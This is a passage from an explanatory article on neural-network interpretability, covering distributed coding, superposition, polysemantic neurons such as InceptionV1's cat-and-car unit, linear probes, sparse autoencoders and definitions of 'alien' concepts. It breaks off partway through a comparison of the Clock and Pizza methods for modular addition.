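# Superposition, distributed coding and the question of alien concepts in neural networks

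## How neural networks represent things, and why single neurons look strange

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Its designers choose the layout and the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that the program's behaviour depends on, and nobody knows beforehand what those numbers will represent. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to find out by recording the numbers that flow through a trained network while it processes a photograph or a sentence, and matching them to things people can name, such as a curved edge, a dog's head or a plural noun.

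A single unit in a neural network often does not match a single concept. It may respond strongly to several things that appear unrelated. The network could be encoding ordinary concepts in a way that people cannot easily read, or it could be using a concept that people do not have. Telling these two cases apart requires some vocabulary, most of it geometric.

### Neurons, activations and directions

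A neural network consists of layers of neurons, which are small calculations. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the neuron's response, which the next layer takes as an input.

A layer's activation is the list of its neurons' responses to one input. In a layer of 500 neurons, the activation is a list of 500 numbers, which specifies a point in a space of 500 dimensions, just as two numbers specify a point on a map.

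Looking at one neuron at a time can be misleading, because a neuron can respond to things that have nothing in common. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose values can be positive or negative. A photograph of a cat puts the layer at the point (3, 4), a photograph of a car puts it at (4, −3), and a photograph of both puts it at the sum of the two, (7, 1). The first neuron rises for both cats and cars. The cat information lies along one direction in the space and the car information along another, and neither direction coincides with a neuron.

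A direction is a fixed set of weights for combining the neurons' values. The direction (0.6, 0.8) adds 0.6 times the first neuron's value to 0.8 times the second's. For the three photographs, this gives 5, 0 and 5, a clean signal for cats. The direction (0.8, −0.6) does the same for cars.

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Direction (0.6, 0.8) | Direction (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
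| Car | 4 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Cat and car | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A set of directions that suffices to describe every point in the space is a basis. The two neurons form one basis and the cat and car directions form another, and either describes the same points without loss. This layer has as many neurons as concepts, so the mixing does not come from any shortage of room. (Where a layer holds more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition, mixing becomes unavoidable.)

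*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that whether neurons are a sensible basis depends on the part of the network. Where the network applies a function to each neuron separately, the neurons' own axes are special, and this encourages concepts to line up with them during training. Such axes are called a privileged basis. Other parts of the network have no privileged basis, such as the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word. An engineer could rotate all of those lists and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the network would give identical outputs even though the individual numbers had all changed. Asking what one of those numbers means is therefore pointless. Even where there is a privileged basis, concepts often fail to line up with it.

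What a direction represents is usually called a feature, but the word has no settled definition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) allow any function that turns the input into a single number. That includes "cat plus car" as well as "cat", but Elhage and colleagues wanted to count "cat plus car" as only a mixture. They considered restricting the word to properties that people understand. But AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might detect a chemical structure that its users didn't at first understand, and they thought that should count too. They settled loosely on properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count any distinct, reusable unit of information as a concept, whether or not people have a name for it, but use "feature"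 only for representations of concepts that people can interpret.

The broader definition of "feature" is safer when the question is whether unfamiliar concepts exist. Under that definition, a feature is any property of the input that the network represents, familiar or not. Networks usually represent features along directions, but some representations are not straight lines, and Barez and colleagues treat the linear picture as an approximation that holds in some settings.

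### Linear probes

The cat direction was given in the two-neuron layer, but in a real network researchers have to find it. The simplest tool for this is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher collects a layer's activations for many inputs, labels each input (cat or no cat), and trains a small classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of the neurons. The learned weights are a direction. Training the probe doesn't change the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers.

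Researchers placed probes, which are simple classifiers, at different depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and used each one to predict the category of a photograph. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell at almost every layer after that, reaching 31% near the end. No layer can add information about the photograph that the pixels lacked, so the information must become easier for a simple classifier to use with depth.

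A successful probe does not prove that a network has learned a concept. Alain and Bengio also tried probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and found that its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe also does not prove that the network uses the concept, because later layers may not use information that an earlier layer carries. One way to test for use is to erase the concept's direction and see whether the network's behaviour changes. In the toy layer, removing the cat component from (7, 1) leaves (4, −3), the point for a car alone. If the network's output then no longer indicates a cat, the network was relying on that direction. If nothing changes, it may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

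Probes also need people to label examples, which limits their use for finding unfamiliar concepts. A probe can find "cat" however thoroughly the neurons mix it with other things, as long as a direction in activation space represents it, but people can't label examples of a property they haven't noticed.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known puzzling neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, presented it as unit 55 of layer mixed4e.

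Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step to increase a chosen neuron's response, until a picture emerges. Ordinary photographs make it harder to isolate what excites the neuron, because they also contain things that don't. But a single generated picture can mislead as well. For one neuron, the method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The procedure was then changed to generate several pictures at once, with a "diversity term" that penalized similarity between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, but they shared a fur texture. The photographs that excited the neuron supported this finding, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

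This kind of variety can also confirm that a neuron has a single meaning. Another neuron yielded several kinds of ball, which look different but belong to one obvious category, unlike the cats, foxes and cars that unit 55 yielded.

Olah and colleagues returned to the neuron three years later and reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The generated pictures showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, reasons that if the neuron tracked something like sleekness, varied pictures should also show other sleek things, such as a snake or a ferret, but they do not.

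This is good evidence that the neuron is not responding to a feature that cats and cars share with other things. A feature shared only by cats and cars would be hard to tell from a plain list of the two. The evidence is not proof, because a handful of generated pictures cannot show everything that might excite a neuron. *Feature Visualization* also warns that pushing the pictures to vary can make them differ in unnatural ways and add stray details.

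A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's value alter the network's behaviour with respect to more than one of those things, which rules out coincidental responses that have no effect. Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

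Estimates of how common interpretable neurons are depend on the method used. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reported a pilot test on an image model in which an automated rating judged 28% of 100 random neurons interpretable, compared with 74% of 100 features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Elhage and colleagues thought clean neurons were rare in large language models. More recently, though, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B accounted almost completely for how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. This account was as compact as the one dictionary features gave.

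In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) seem to offer a partial reconciliation. They tested how easily a neuron's examples can be told apart from those of other neurons. When they used only the examples with the strongest responses, neurons did about as well as learned dictionary features. When they used examples from the whole range of responses, neurons did noticeably worse. The same neuron can therefore look clean or mixed depending on which examples the observer collects.

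### Two explanations

The definition of a polysemantic neuron depends on a human judgement of what is "unrelated", so unit 55 could have two explanations. The network may have separate concepts of cat and car, much as people do, but encode them in an unfamiliar way, each along a direction that crosses several neurons, as in the two-neuron layer. Or the neuron may stand for a non-human concept, a single property that cat faces, cat legs and car fronts share but that people have never picked out.

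A text can be hard to understand because it is in code or because its concepts are unfamiliar. Most people could not understand a bread recipe written in cipher, or the sentence "A sheaf is flasque if every restriction map is surjective" in an advanced geometry textbook. With the key to the cipher, they could read the recipe and would find only familiar things such as flour, water and salt. The geometry sentence is already legible, but they would need a teacher, and possibly a year, to learn the concepts in it.

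Mixed neurons are more like a cipher in which each symbol depends on several letters at once, so that no symbol means anything alone. In a simple cipher, where each symbol replaces one letter, every symbol still has its own meaning, like a clean neuron whose label is missing. Alain and Bengio illustrate the same situation with a photograph of a lion beside the raw bytes of an image file of the same lion. The bytes contain at least as much information, but nobody would quickly recognize the lion from them.

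InceptionV1 contains a small example of each explanation. Some of its neurons respond to curves in two very different orientations. When *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to one of them, the neuron split mainly into two single-curve features, with a double-curve feature left over. The leftover feature shrank as the researchers made the autoencoder sparser, which suggests that it was largely an artifact of the autoencoder. Decoding was therefore enough to make sense of this neuron. Other neurons in the network respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other. These confused Olah and colleagues until they realized that the pattern helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Understanding these neurons took a new idea rather than decoding.

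A concept in a network may be both unfamiliar to us and encoded in a way that is hard to read. Whether we can decode a neuron is no evidence of whether the concept behind it is familiar. "Alien" has a narrower meaning than "unfamiliar". It describes a concept that matters to the network's behaviour and that humans could not understand even with unlimited teaching. The varied pictures for unit 55 make its encoding the more likely reason it is hard to interpret.

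If a neural network encodes familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way, someone checking the system needs a tool that can recover those concepts, and can then judge whether the system relies on the right ones. Decoding is not enough when the network uses a concept that people lack. The checker may have an accurate readout but no way to judge it, or may give the concept the name of the nearest familiar one and approve the system based on that misunderstanding.

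## How distributed coding and superposition store familiar concepts

### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to store a concept in a network is to give it its own neuron. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns for many concepts. The idea is a little older than that chapter, as the earliest entry on representation in *Geoffrey E. Hinton's Publications* is a 1981 paper on networks of concepts in parallel hardware.

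Suppose a network stores chimpanzees and gorillas as similar patterns. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the connections from the neurons that are active for chimpanzees. Many of those neurons are also active for gorillas, so the network becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. This kind of generalization is often reasonable. Between unrelated items, the same effect is harmful, and Hinton and colleagues called it interference. Storing items as patterns at right angles to one another would prevent interference, but it would also prevent useful generalization.

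A distributed code can be precise even if each neuron in it responds to a wide range of inputs. Hinton and colleagues considered neurons that each respond to a dot anywhere inside a large circular zone, with many zones overlapping. One active neuron gives only a rough position, but all the active neurons together narrow it down to the small area where their zones overlap. Larger zones make the code more accurate because a moving dot crosses more edges, which changes the set of active neurons more often. For a feature with d adjustable properties, such as position, size and orientation, accuracy is proportional to the number of neurons times the zone's radius to the power d − 1. With six properties, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. The scheme requires features to be sparse, meaning that only a few are present at a time. It fails if many dots are present at once, since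 each zone then contains several.

In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton compares the word "distributed" to "moving", because both make sense only relative to something else. Every neuron stands for something, even if only "a dot somewhere in this zone", and its code is local relative to that. The same code is distributed relative to a different list of concepts, such as exact positions. Whether a neuron seems to mix concepts therefore depends on which concepts the observer lists.

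Elhage and colleagues point out that "distributed coding" covers two different ways of saving neurons. Take sixteen items, made up of four shapes in four colours. A local code needs 16 neurons, one for each item, such as "red triangle". Splitting each item into its shape and colour reduces this to eight, with four shape neurons and four colour neurons. A binary code, in which each item is a different pattern of on and off, needs only four. This code holds more items than it has neurons, which is superposition, but it can represent only one item at a time.

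### Rotated codes and superposition

A code can spread every concept over every neuron without superposition. The two-neuron layer for cats and cars does this. Its concept directions are at right angles, so a change of basis undoes the mixing completely.

Rotating the directions alone can therefore make neurons polysemantic. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition using the angles between the features' directions, which rotation doesn't change. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap (are not at right angles) and a single decoder can still recover each feature to a chosen accuracy. A decoder is any procedure that works back from the neurons' values to the features.

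Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write superposition as

y = Az

Here z lists the strengths of n features, y lists the responses of m neurons, and m is smaller than n. A is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. Multiplying z by A adds up the columns, each scaled by the strength of its feature. A space with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another, so some of the n columns must overlap, and no rotation can give every feature its own neuron.

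### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer of two neurons has to hold three concepts: cat, car and poetry. Each concept gets a direction of length 1, at 30, 150 and 270 degrees around a circle, so that any two are 120 degrees apart. In neuron values, cat is (0.87, 0.5), car is (−0.87, 0.5) and poetry is (0, −1). Written out, y = Az becomes:

neuron 1 = 0.87 × cat − 0.87 × car

neuron 2 = 0.5 × cat + 0.5 × car − 1 × poetry

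The second neuron gives 0.5 for either a cat or a car. Someone who looked only at this neuron would see that it responds to both, much like unit 55.

Reading a concept means projecting the layer's point onto the concept's direction, by taking the weighted sum that the direction specifies, and then replacing a negative result with zero. For a cat alone, the cat reading is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The car reading is −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5 and the poetry reading is also −0.5, so both become 0.

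| Present in the input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Poetry reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Poetry | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two neurons represent three concepts, but any concept that appears alone can be recovered exactly. Shi and colleagues show that this holds at every strength, so a weak cat signal gives an equally weak cat reading and no reading for the other two concepts.

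When a cat and a car appear together, each concept's reading is 0.5 instead of 1 because each adds −0.5 to the other's, an effect called interference. The cat reading alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a clear cat beside a car from a faint cat alone. When all three concepts are present, their directions cancel and the layer gives the same values as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

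A better decoder would help with the pair. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to store red, green and blue in two numbers. If a colour contains at most two of the three, and no negative amounts, its point determines both amounts. Under the same limits, only one cat plus one car gives (0, 1), so a decoder that searched for that combination would recover both at full strength. If all three ingredients are allowed, different mixtures can share a point, as a dark red and a salmon pink do.

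### Why sparsity makes it pay

Whether the triangle is better than leaving out a concept depends on how often the concepts appear together. Suppose each concept appears in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. A code that gave cat and car a neuron each and left out poetry would be wrong whenever poetry appeared, on 1% of inputs. The triangle is wrong only when two or three concepts appear together, on about 0.03% of inputs. If each concept appears in 10% of inputs, the code without poetry is wrong on 10% of inputs and the triangle on 2.8%. At 50% the two codes are wrong equally often, and above that the triangle is worse.

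Shi and colleagues find the same threshold in an even smaller case, where one neuron represents two features, one with positive values and the other with negative values. If each feature appears with probability p, the neuron fails only when both appear, which happens with probability p². A neuron that represents only one of the features fails whenever the other appears, which happens with probability p. When features are rare, p² is much smaller than p, so the neuron fails far less often if it represents both.

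In the one-neuron case, the reading becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer, but only with the step that replaces negatives with zero. The best linear readout without that step accounts for only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a concept that the network stores well, and Shi and colleagues warn against taking a low score as proof that the concept is absent.

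### What the toy models showed

The triangle shows that such a code is possible, but not that training would produce one. Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 with networks small enough to inspect completely. The inputs were artificial lists of features. Each feature was zero with a set probability, which the researchers called its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into a few neurons, y = Az, and then tried to rebuild it as

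z′ = ReLU(Aᵀy + b)

Aᵀy is the projection of y onto each feature's direction, b is a list of offsets called biases, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusted A and b to make z′ close to z, giving more weight to errors on features the researchers had marked as important.

One network had two neurons and five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU never kept more features than they had neurons, at any sparsity.

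This happens because representing another feature reduces the error on that feature but adds error through interference if its direction overlaps with others. In a purely linear network, the added error always outweighs the reduction once the dimensions run out. ReLU changes this balance by setting negative values to zero, so negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active. This favours directions that point away from each other, as in the opposite pairs and the triangle.

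In a pentagon, some interference is positive. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature gives each of its neighbours a false reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 brings those readings down to zero. It also cuts the true reading from 1 to 0.69, which the network can offset by scaling up its weights. A weaker feature still reads too low, and one below 0.31 reads as zero.

The networks switched abruptly from one arrangement to another. With 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, they tended to stay at half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, because storing features in opposite pairs works so well. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the basic results. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably carry over to full-sized networks, but they were much less sure that the geometry would.

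The toy networks also tended to place features that always occurred together at right angles, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions along the same line. If larger networks do the same, features that rarely appear together are good candidates for sharing neurons, so an observer should not expect a mixed neuron's meanings to have a common theme.

Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Giving each feature its own neurons would take two per feature, but when the features were sparse enough, the networks still approximated the function, with every neuron responding to many features. Computing with features takes more neurons than storing them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, computing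 M outputs takes at least on the order of √(M log M) neurons. For a million outputs, that is a few thousand neurons, ignoring constant factors.

### How many neurons are enough

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, deals with the general problem of recovering a long list from fewer measurements than it has entries. Liu and colleagues give two conditions under which recovery is exact. At most k of the n features may be active at once, where k is much smaller than n. The table A must also roughly preserve the distances between sparse lists, so that two different lists don't end up at almost the same point. A table of random numbers very probably does this if the number of neurons is on the order of

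m ≈ k ln(n/k)

For a million features with 100 active at a time, k ln(n/k) is 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920 dimensions. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the real requirement may be several times larger. Doubling the number of features to two million adds only about 70 to the figure, while doubling the number of active features adds about 780. So many features can fit because, although a space of m dimensions has at most m directions exactly at right angles, the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m.

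Elhage and colleagues note that if each feature is active for a fixed share of inputs, k grows along with n, and the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of neurons. The formula therefore doesn't mean that a layer can hold an exponential number of features in practice.

The guarantee also assumes a decoder that searches for the sparsest list that would explain each point. The next layer of a network does something simpler. Shi and colleagues report that if a single linear readout has to work for every combination of active features, the number of neurons it needs grows almost as k². Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed the decoder from the toy models, which projects, adds a bias and applies ReLU. For suitable tables A, it correctly identifies the active features in nearly all random patterns with up to about m/ln n of them. If it has to be right for every possible pattern,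 the limit is closer to √m. With 10,000 neurons and a million features, these limits are roughly 700 and 100 active features, again ignoring constants.

Liu and colleagues describe information in superposition as scrambled but not destroyed. Two networks can scramble the same features differently, which lowers their scores on common measures of similarity. Superposition therefore encodes familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. For example, a suitable decoder can still recover the ordinary concept of a cat, even though no single neuron represents it.

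### Mixed neurons without superposition

In a layer with superposition, some neurons must be mixed, but a mixed neuron does not prove superposition. The online essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes several other causes of mixed neurons.

One reason several features can share a neuron is chance, since training starts from random weights that can happen to tie them to the same neuron. Work by Lecomte and others, which Shi and colleagues review, found that this overlap can persist even in networks with enough neurons for every feature, and *Spectral Superposition* adds that further training reinforces it. The overlap is more likely to last when features are sparse. If two features seldom occur together, sharing a neuron seldom causes an error, so training does little to separate them.

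Correlation can also merge features. In the toy models, when features a and b always appeared together and the network had room for only one, it stored (a + b)/√2, their sum scaled to length 1, and dropped the difference. A neuron for that sum would respond to either feature. Real datasets contain many correlations that people miss, such as traces left by particular cameras. But the essay argues that this probably doesn't explain neurons whose meanings are plainly unrelated.

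A network may also need to mix its inputs in order to do its job. Suppose it has to multiply x by y. Its neurons can only add weighted inputs and apply a simple function, but there is an identity that turns multiplication into addition and squaring:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. ReLU neurons can approximate a square with a few straight segments, and a trained network with four neurons did roughly this. The problem has only two dimensions and there is no superposition, but an observer who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic.

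Such a neuron encodes x + y cleanly, and it seems mixed only because the observer's list of concepts includes x and y but not their sum. Here the missing concept is simple, but a network could also use a combination that nobody has thought of. An observer might then mistake a concept that people lack for a mixture of familiar ones.

Some codes are not linear. If a direction stands for a concept, then a longer activation in that direction should mean more of the same concept. The essay cites an experiment by the AI company Conjecture in which scaling one layer's activations in InceptionV1 changed the network's label for a picture from "cougar" to "fire screen". In theory, a network could store memorised answers in the binary digits of its weights, without anything that could properly be called a feature. The essay describes the known constructions of this kind as too delicate for ordinary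 training to produce.

How much each cause contributes is unclear. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, but the explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons. This suggests neurons with a simple description are rare, but it doesn't show why. The essay gives no clear example of mixing without superposition in a full-sized network, and its author believes superposition causes a substantial part of the mixing. Shi and colleagues set a stricter test for superposition, which requires researchers to recover more features from a layer than it has neurons.

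*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the amount of superposition in a layer. The method uses the activity of a sparse autoencoder to calculate how many neurons the features would need to avoid interference. If the result is larger than the number of neurons in the layer, the layer is in superposition. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by the quality of the autoencoder.

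### How a sparse autoencoder works

The guarantees of compressed sensing assume that the decoder has A, the table of feature directions. Researchers studying a trained network have only the activations y, for as many inputs as they choose to run, and must infer both the directions and the strengths of the features from them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released that year. The procedure has four steps.

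1. Record the activations y of one layer while the model processes a large amount of text.
2. For each entry i in a large dictionary, compute a weighted sum of the values in y, add a bias and replace a negative result with zero. This is the encoder, and its output fᵢ is the strength of entry i.
3. Rebuild the activation by adding up the entries' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, together with a fixed offset b. This is the decoder: ŷ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.
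4. Adjust the weights, biases and directions to reduce the loss, averaged over all the recorded activations:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that sums the strengths of all active dictionary entries, each multiplied by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖. Without ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

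The SAE separates concepts because its training penalises the total strength of the dictionary entries it uses. The dictionary has many more entries than y has values, so countless combinations would rebuild the same activation. In the layer with cat, car and poetry, one possible dictionary has an entry for each direction along the two neurons' axes. It rebuilds a cat from 0.87 of one entry and 0.5 of another, for a total strength of 1.37. A dictionary of the three concept directions rebuilds the cat from a single entry with a strength of 1. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours the concept directions. This training needs no examples labelled "cat", which gives the SAE an advantage over a linear probe when the observer doesn't know what to look for.

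The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong entry. A cat and a car together put the layer at (0, 1), where the penalty is 2 with separate entries for "cat" and "car" but 1 with a single entry that points straight up. If cats and cars often appeared together, the SAE might learn an entry for "cat and car" even if the network represented them separately.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use.

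Among these were entries for recognisable subjects. One responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and also to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to discussions of brain science. The researchers chose these examples because they were easy to interpret, but the bridge entry also responded weakly to other bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model may treat these as related, that the SAE may separate features imperfectly, or that interference may cause these weak responses.

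Artificial data allow a more direct check, because the researchers know the true features. Liu and colleagues trained SAEs on compressed activations without revealing these features. The SAEs kept only a fixed number of the strongest entries, instead of penalizing each one, and recovered the features at least in part. A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers need separate evidence to tell whether an SAE's entries are the model's own features.

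## What would make a network's concept alien

Writers on AI often call a machine's thinking "alien" when they only mean that it is strange. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the word more narrowly. They write C_M for the set of concepts that a machine uses and C_H for the set that a human interpreter has. Removing the human's concepts from the machine's leaves

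C_M \ C_H

A concept in this remainder is non-human, but people may still be able to learn it with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve "alien" for concepts in the remainder that affect the machine's computation and that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. The effect matters because a network might contain untranslatable patterns that don't change its behaviour, and these wouldn't prevent people from understanding the network.

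The size of the remainder depends on whose concepts C_H contains. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat a concept as interpretable only relative to a particular person. For example, "intraepithelial" may be essential in explaining a diagnosis to a doctor but gibberish to the patient. If C_H contained only one patient's concepts, many medical concepts would count as non-human. To ask whether networks have concepts that people lack, C_H has to include every concept that anyone has. It also has to exclude concepts that people could learn but haven't, since otherwise the remainder would contain nothing people could learn.

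Other authors use "alien" more loosely. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes AlphaZero's chess concepts as "alien, but learnable", which would be a contradiction under the narrow definition. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares an AI that reasons with exotic physics to a modern physicist explaining electronics to people in the year 500. Those people would have struggled, but their descendants learned the physics, so the concepts were new to people in 500 but not alien in the narrow sense.

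### From familiar to untranslatable

The simplest case is a concept that people have and can name, such as a cat or a plural noun. People also have concepts that their language has no word for. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the Dutch word "gezelligheid", a sense of warmth and cosiness, often among friends. English has no equivalent, but most English speakers know the feeling. If a network had a feature for it, an English-speaking researcher might struggle to label the feature even though they had the concept.

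A new concept is one that people don't have but can learn, like the chess concepts that researchers taught to four grandmasters. Whether people can learn a concept depends on the student and the teacher. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best when a task is slightly beyond what they can do alone. They propose that language models should work out what a user already knows and teach from there. A beginner's failure to grasp a chess concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is alien.

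An untranslatable concept is harder to illustrate, since anyone who could explain the example would have translated it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) avoids this problem by separating identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might know where a representation is, which inputs activate it and what happens when they change it, and still be unable to say what it stands for. One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "An expectation that is later revised" roughly describes all three, but the model might be grouping them by something more specific.

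They call such representations "xeno-representations", and define them as anything a model represents and uses that has no adequate human counterpart. This definition is broader than the narrow sense of "alien". Another of their hypothetical examples is a representation that makes distant parts of a text more likely to share a spelling feature. This is an odd thing for a model to represent, but anyone can understand the description.

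"Untranslatable" has to mean that a concept has no description short enough for people to use, because a list of the states that have a property always describes it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that a network with N possible internal states has 2^N possible properties, one for each way of dividing the states into those that have the property and those that don't. Ten neurons that can only be on or off have 1,024 states, and so 2^1,024 possible properties, a number with more than 300 digits. Most properties have no description much shorter than the list of states, and for 500 such neurons nobody could write the list down. There is no exact length at which a description becomes too long to use.

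Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that a network has no use for, so the same arithmetic does not show that networks must have alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and treat whether xeno-representations exist in trained models as an open empirical question.

### When two concepts are the same

Subtracting C_H from C_M requires deciding when a machine's concept is the same as a person's. One possible test is whether the two apply to the same inputs. In 2017, OpenAI reported that a language model had a "sentiment neuron", whose activation indicated fairly well whether texts in a standard collection were positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call the neuron's concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has yet worked out.

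Two concepts can also agree on a set of examples by coincidence. If every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass, a cow detector and a grass detector can pick out the same photographs. But only the cow detector will respond to a cow on a beach. A second test is therefore whether two concepts are unaffected by the same changes. Marconato and colleagues use a formal version, in which an experimenter holds one property of an object fixed, such as its shape, and changes the others, such as its colour. A unit that represents only shape should keep the same value throughout.

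Two concepts might also count as the same if they play the same part in the computation. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes how researchers trained a new word for the language model Gemma 3 4B. When they asked for the kind of answer the word named, the model replied in a single sentence. When they asked for synonyms of the word, the model's list included "lack". They call such a word a machine-only synonym, because it is linked to the model's behaviour but makes little sense to people. A model may therefore recognise the same texts as examples of "lack" that people do and still use the word differently.

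### Two ways to add on a circle

These tests can disagree about networks small enough to take apart. The networks learned modular addition, which works like a clock face: three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does this with 113 numbers instead of 12. It places each number a on a circle, using the values cos wa and sin wa, where w is the angle between one number and the next. It then combines a and b using two identities from trigonometry:

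cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

This is the same as turning through the angle for a and then the angle for b. The network scores each possible answer c by computing cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

On a 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees. For 10 + 3, the correct answer, 1, scores cos 360° = 1, but the wrong answer 2 scores nearly as high, at cos 330° = 0.87. Adding the scores from a second circle with steps of 150 degrees widens the gap, so that the correct answer scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five circles, each with its own frequency. Performance fell to chance when they removed those five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead.

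Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and found that some networks use a different one, which they named the Pizza. A Pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between a and b and finds which slice of the disc that point falls in. For one circle, the two methods score an answer c as follows:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

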